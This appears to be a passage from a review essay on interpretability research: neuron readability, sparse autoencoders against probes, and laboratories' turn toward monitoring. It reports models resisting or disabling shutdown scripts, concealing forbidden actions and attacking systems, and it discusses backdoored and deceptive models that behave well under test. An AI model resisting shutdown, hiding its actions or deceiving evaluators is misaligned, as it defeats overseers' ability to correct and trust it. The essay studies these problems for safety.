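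The researchers steered very strongly, starting with a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer. If the reply was incoherent, they shortened the vector in steps to half that length or less. With steering this strong, about a third of replies changed when the same prompt was processed alongside different prompts. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in three different batch arrangements. Claude Haiku labelled all the replies, and no human checked the labels. The catalogue is a good place to look for odd effects, but the researchers tested only one question, "Who are you?", and a neuron that changes the answer to it may do something else on another prompt.

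### What fine-tuning does to neurons

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately given a fault. Some models had backdoors, some had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad example, and others had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons already had from pretraining.

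Fine-tuning mostly puts a model's existing functions to a new use, so a description of what a neuron does in the original model is still a useful guide afterwards, and an auditor doesn't have to interpret the altered model all over again. The auditor can list the neurons that have changed, read their descriptions and guess at the trained behaviour. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights in this way. The methods require a copy of the original model, but the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour.

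Such models may be unusually easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the original model's internal values from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated random text. Steering with that difference makes the model write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. Narrow training evidently leaves a strong trace in the model's internal values whatever text it processes. A fault that arose during long training on varied data might leave a weaker trace, so success on these deliberately faulty models is only a first step.

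Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to models trained to forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Whether neurons are readable without an autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata helped establish the view that the essay now rejects, which is called superposition. On this view, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything.

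Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata retrained it on the same data and at the same size, but with later improvements in architecture, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Superposition would predict that they'd cover unrelated concepts.

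For language models, the essay gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of unrelated jobs can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the two were unrelated.

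Cammarata admits that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. In *David Africa's Shortform*, a forum summary of the essay, Africa (2026) calls its thesis a working hypothesis for now and the most optimistic version of that thesis highly speculative.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study with Cammarata among its authors, offer firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then asked another model to use it. The descriptions were good enough to

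- tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy
- simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage that could be repaired after removing it
- write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% figure is the most impressive of these because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text is easy to tell apart from text about, say, Colorado. Telling text about Colorado from text about Utah would be harder. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

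Older results fit Cammarata's view less well. Crowdworkers found the sparse autoencoder features in Marks and colleagues' Pythia classifier far easier to interpret than its neurons. Cammarata could attribute this to the model, since Pythia-70M is tiny, or to the tools, since its neurons had no descriptions written by agents. But nobody has repeated the comparison on a large recent model with the new methods.

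Even if the essay is right about single neurons, changing a neuron we can interpret isn't necessarily a good way to control a model. Li and Subramani found that the neurons responsible for a task mostly differ from one prompt to the next, and Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An engineer could understand all of those neurons and still have trouble deciding which to change for a prompt they haven't seen.

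## How researchers and laboratories judge the practical value

Researchers who think they can understand a model's neurons and circuits still disagree about whether this is the best way to make models safer. In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind debated the question with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued that existing explanations captured too little of what a model does for anyone to rely on them, and that interpretability had yet to beat simpler methods at a task people needed done.

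Later work has partly met the demand for useful results. PISCES erased concepts with less damage to related knowledge than fine-tuning did, and Anthropic used steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The complaint that explanations are incomplete still applies. Two years after the dialogue, Nanda's own team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering felt far out of reach, and thanked Shlegeris and Greenblatt for making many of the same points earlier.

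### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping these could turn any internal vector into readable features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tried using the features for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a model's internal values. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on new ones. They expected a detector limited to a few readable features to handle the new jailbreaks better, because it should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

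An ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole internal vector, was nearly perfect. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues also found that an ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions did worse than one trained on the original vectors, so the autoencoder had probably lost some of the relevant information.

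Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested autoencoder probes on 113 datasets and under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they chose the most promising probe from a set of standard methods, then added autoencoder probes to the set and chose again. This didn't consistently improve results, although autoencoder probes performed best on some datasets.

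Sparse autoencoder features at first seemed good for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods did about as well on these tasks too. Even SHIFT's success looks less distinctive now, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, newer autoencoders reconstruct internal values more accurately but are not much better for probing.

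Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so these results are not independent. The results also concern detection, where a probe is trained on labelled examples of a known concept. They provide little evidence about whether features help people find concepts nobody had thought to label, or help them change a model's behaviour.

### Google DeepMind starts from the task

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and seven colleagues explained that they had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and now wanted to solve specific safety problems with whatever method worked.

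Part of their argument is that they learned much more from the practical tests than from their earlier measure of progress. During the autoencoder work, they had measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's internal values with a given number of active features. A perfect score would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how much a small improvement in an imperfect score mattered. They now recommend choosing a "North Star", such as being able to test future models that can tell when they are being tested, and then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on a current model.

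One of their examples resembles SHIFT. The proxy task is to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appears in every fine-tuning example, without changing the data. After several methods failed, researchers supervised by the team found that ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training worked. This method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example becomes badly behaved in general.

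The team also wants researchers to try easy methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Without examining the model's internals, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and Gemini then always complied. However, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clarified prompt.

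By these standards, much of the evidence from circuit research is weak. Google DeepMind doesn't expect useful discoveries from very small models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not appear in leading models. It would hold the indirect object circuit to a higher standard than a study of a current model's misbehaviour. The team accepts research aimed at understanding, but wants it to make predictions that could fail. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, ablating that direction should make the model comply.

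The DeepMind team's leading example is Anthropic's attempt to steer Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. A vector from one pair of prompts worked best, which the team takes as a reason to try simple methods. The team is too confident when it says that the test of the model's alignment broke and interpretability researchers fixed it, because Anthropic could not rule out that steering itself caused some of the misbehaviour. The team acknowledges this possibility in a note but thinks it unlikely.

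The project also did not begin the way the team recommends. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic did the work, told the team that it started from curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help during the research. Optimising for a higher rate of misbehaviour would have been harmful here, because the researchers needed an unbiased measurement of that rate.

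### Anthropic turns to monitoring and causes

A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Reading a model's written reasoning, the easy method that explained Gemini's behaviour, may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models reason more internally, researchers will have a greater need for tools that inspect internal values directly.

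A comparison between an internal method and the simpler baseline of reading the model's reasoning is valid only for the models tested, and the baseline could become less effective as models improve. A team that waited for the baseline to fail before developing an alternative might not have one ready in time.

Lindsey's other main reason is that Claude and other models have already attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. Interpretability can help answer these questions even if it doesn't provide a way to control the model.

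Many failures of control matter less when the goal is to monitor or investigate a model. A monitor only has to flag a problem, so a readout of the model's activations can be useful even if editing them along the same direction doesn't change the model's behavior. Finding the cause of a behavior is harder, because an investigator could easily mistake information that the model carries but doesn't use for the reason it acted.

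Anthropic still does basic science. Lindsey keeps research on how models think and how training generalises, but no longer treats fully breaking a model into components as the main way to understand these. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) recently described a better way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers in *Circuits Updates*. The original method, the Jacobian lens, uses matrices that describe how small changes in one layer's values would affect later values. It averages these matrices, some of them very noisy, over many positions in many texts. The new version sorts the internal values into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, which would be useful for monitoring.

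### The optimistic case and its baselines

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about control in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They object that most surveys treat mechanistic interpretability as an observational science, and they collect over 200 papers to show that it can also improve models. Their procedure is to locate the components responsible for a behaviour and intervene on them to improve the model's alignment, capability or efficiency. The applications include safety, bias, multilingual ability, reasoning and more efficient training.

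The strongest evidence for the practical value of these methods is the breadth of their successes. If the same few operations help with many different problems, the successes are unlikely to be peculiar to one model or task. But published papers mostly describe methods that worked, so a long list of successes can't show how often an engineer should expect a method to work.

Three methods that the survey covers had mixed results against the alternatives. ROME beat fine-tuning at changing single facts. When researchers used its successor, MEMIT, to erase a whole subject, it damaged general knowledge far more than fine-tuning methods did, though it was not designed for that task. Steering with sparse autoencoder features did worse than prompting in AxBench.

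Locating the responsible components, the first step of the procedure, doesn't always help. It helped in Yan and Yao's work on insecure code, but hardly at all in Hase and colleagues' work on facts. A successful intervention therefore doesn't by itself show that interpretability is the reason it worked.

### Whether understanding makes models safer

Barez and colleagues regard mechanistic interpretability as one method among several, to be combined with tests of behaviour. It can support editing, steering and monitoring, but they consider it unclear whether current techniques are good enough for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

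Those failures are also the best argument for the research. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspects a test, in which case no number of good answers would show that it is safe. Evidence from inside the model could reveal a difference between it and a safe model that doesn't appear in its answers.

Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can make people trust a model more than they should. This false confidence is especially dangerous when the model hides the behaviour being explained, because researchers may be unable to check the explanation against what the model does, as they can with ordinary behaviour. Good causal evidence can mislead even in much easier cases, as it did with the filter heads in Llama-70B when the question came before the list.

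Testing on practical tasks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxy tasks among the field's open problems. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that might pass every test by recognising explicit statements such as "I should lie now", then miss a model that deceives without stating its intention. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could differ from what they care about.

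Barez and colleagues also count neglecting other research as a risk. A scientifically sound method can still be a poor use of people's time if another approach would reduce the danger faster.

### Research whose uses come later

The main objection to the pragmatic approach is that it may prevent the most important discoveries. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and to consider only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Important discoveries often come from curiosity, and a researcher who must justify each project by its expected effect may never start the work that leads to them.

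Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can greatly reduce risk without a deep theory of intelligence. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. This last reply is about how people should choose projects, and it doesn't show that focused work would have produced the same discoveries.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a narrower objection, about how researchers evaluate methods. Methods that examine a model's internals take extra work, and if researchers keep only those that outperform other methods, they will select for better scores rather than understanding. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes internal values in words. A description can be useful in an audit, but nobody can trace which part of the internal vector produced it, and the model that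 writes it may make things up.

The history of probes offers some support for basic research. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to studies from around 2015 to 2017, in which researchers asked whether a network's internal values contained information about grammar or sentence length. Probes later beat sparse autoencoders at monitoring for harmful requests, a use those researchers were not pursuing, and are now the simple baseline in such comparisons. This is one success, and people remember the tools that turned out to be useful, so it doesn't tell us how often basic research produces them.

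Google DeepMind accepts much of this. Its team disagrees internally about how much basic science the field needs, but agrees that some researchers should pursue it. It argues that the next researcher to join should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. The available estimates give this some support. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. But the categories overlap, with Lee Sharkey named in both, and reverse engineering is not always driven by curiosity alone.

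As a compromise, the team suggests that researchers on exploratory projects follow an interesting question for about two weeks, then look for a prediction or task that could test what they learned. Two weeks is short for developing a new theory, and the team allows longer for work such as designing new architectures. It also concedes that Lindsey's group can reasonably set looser limits, since people among the first to examine a new model are likely to find something interesting.

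The case for investing in full understanding also depends on why earlier attempts failed. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now considers most neurons in Qwen3-32B readable, and reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. These results come from different models and measures, but they suggest that poor tools made networks seem harder to understand than they are.

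If that is right, it would weaken two of the DeepMind team's reasons for giving up on complete reverse-engineering, namely superposition and the errors that autoencoders leave behind. The team's other reasons would remain, because models would still compensate for ablated parts, and researchers would still have to follow models' computations through long tasks that involve many random choices and outside tools.

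At least one large laboratory has shown interest in the idea. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
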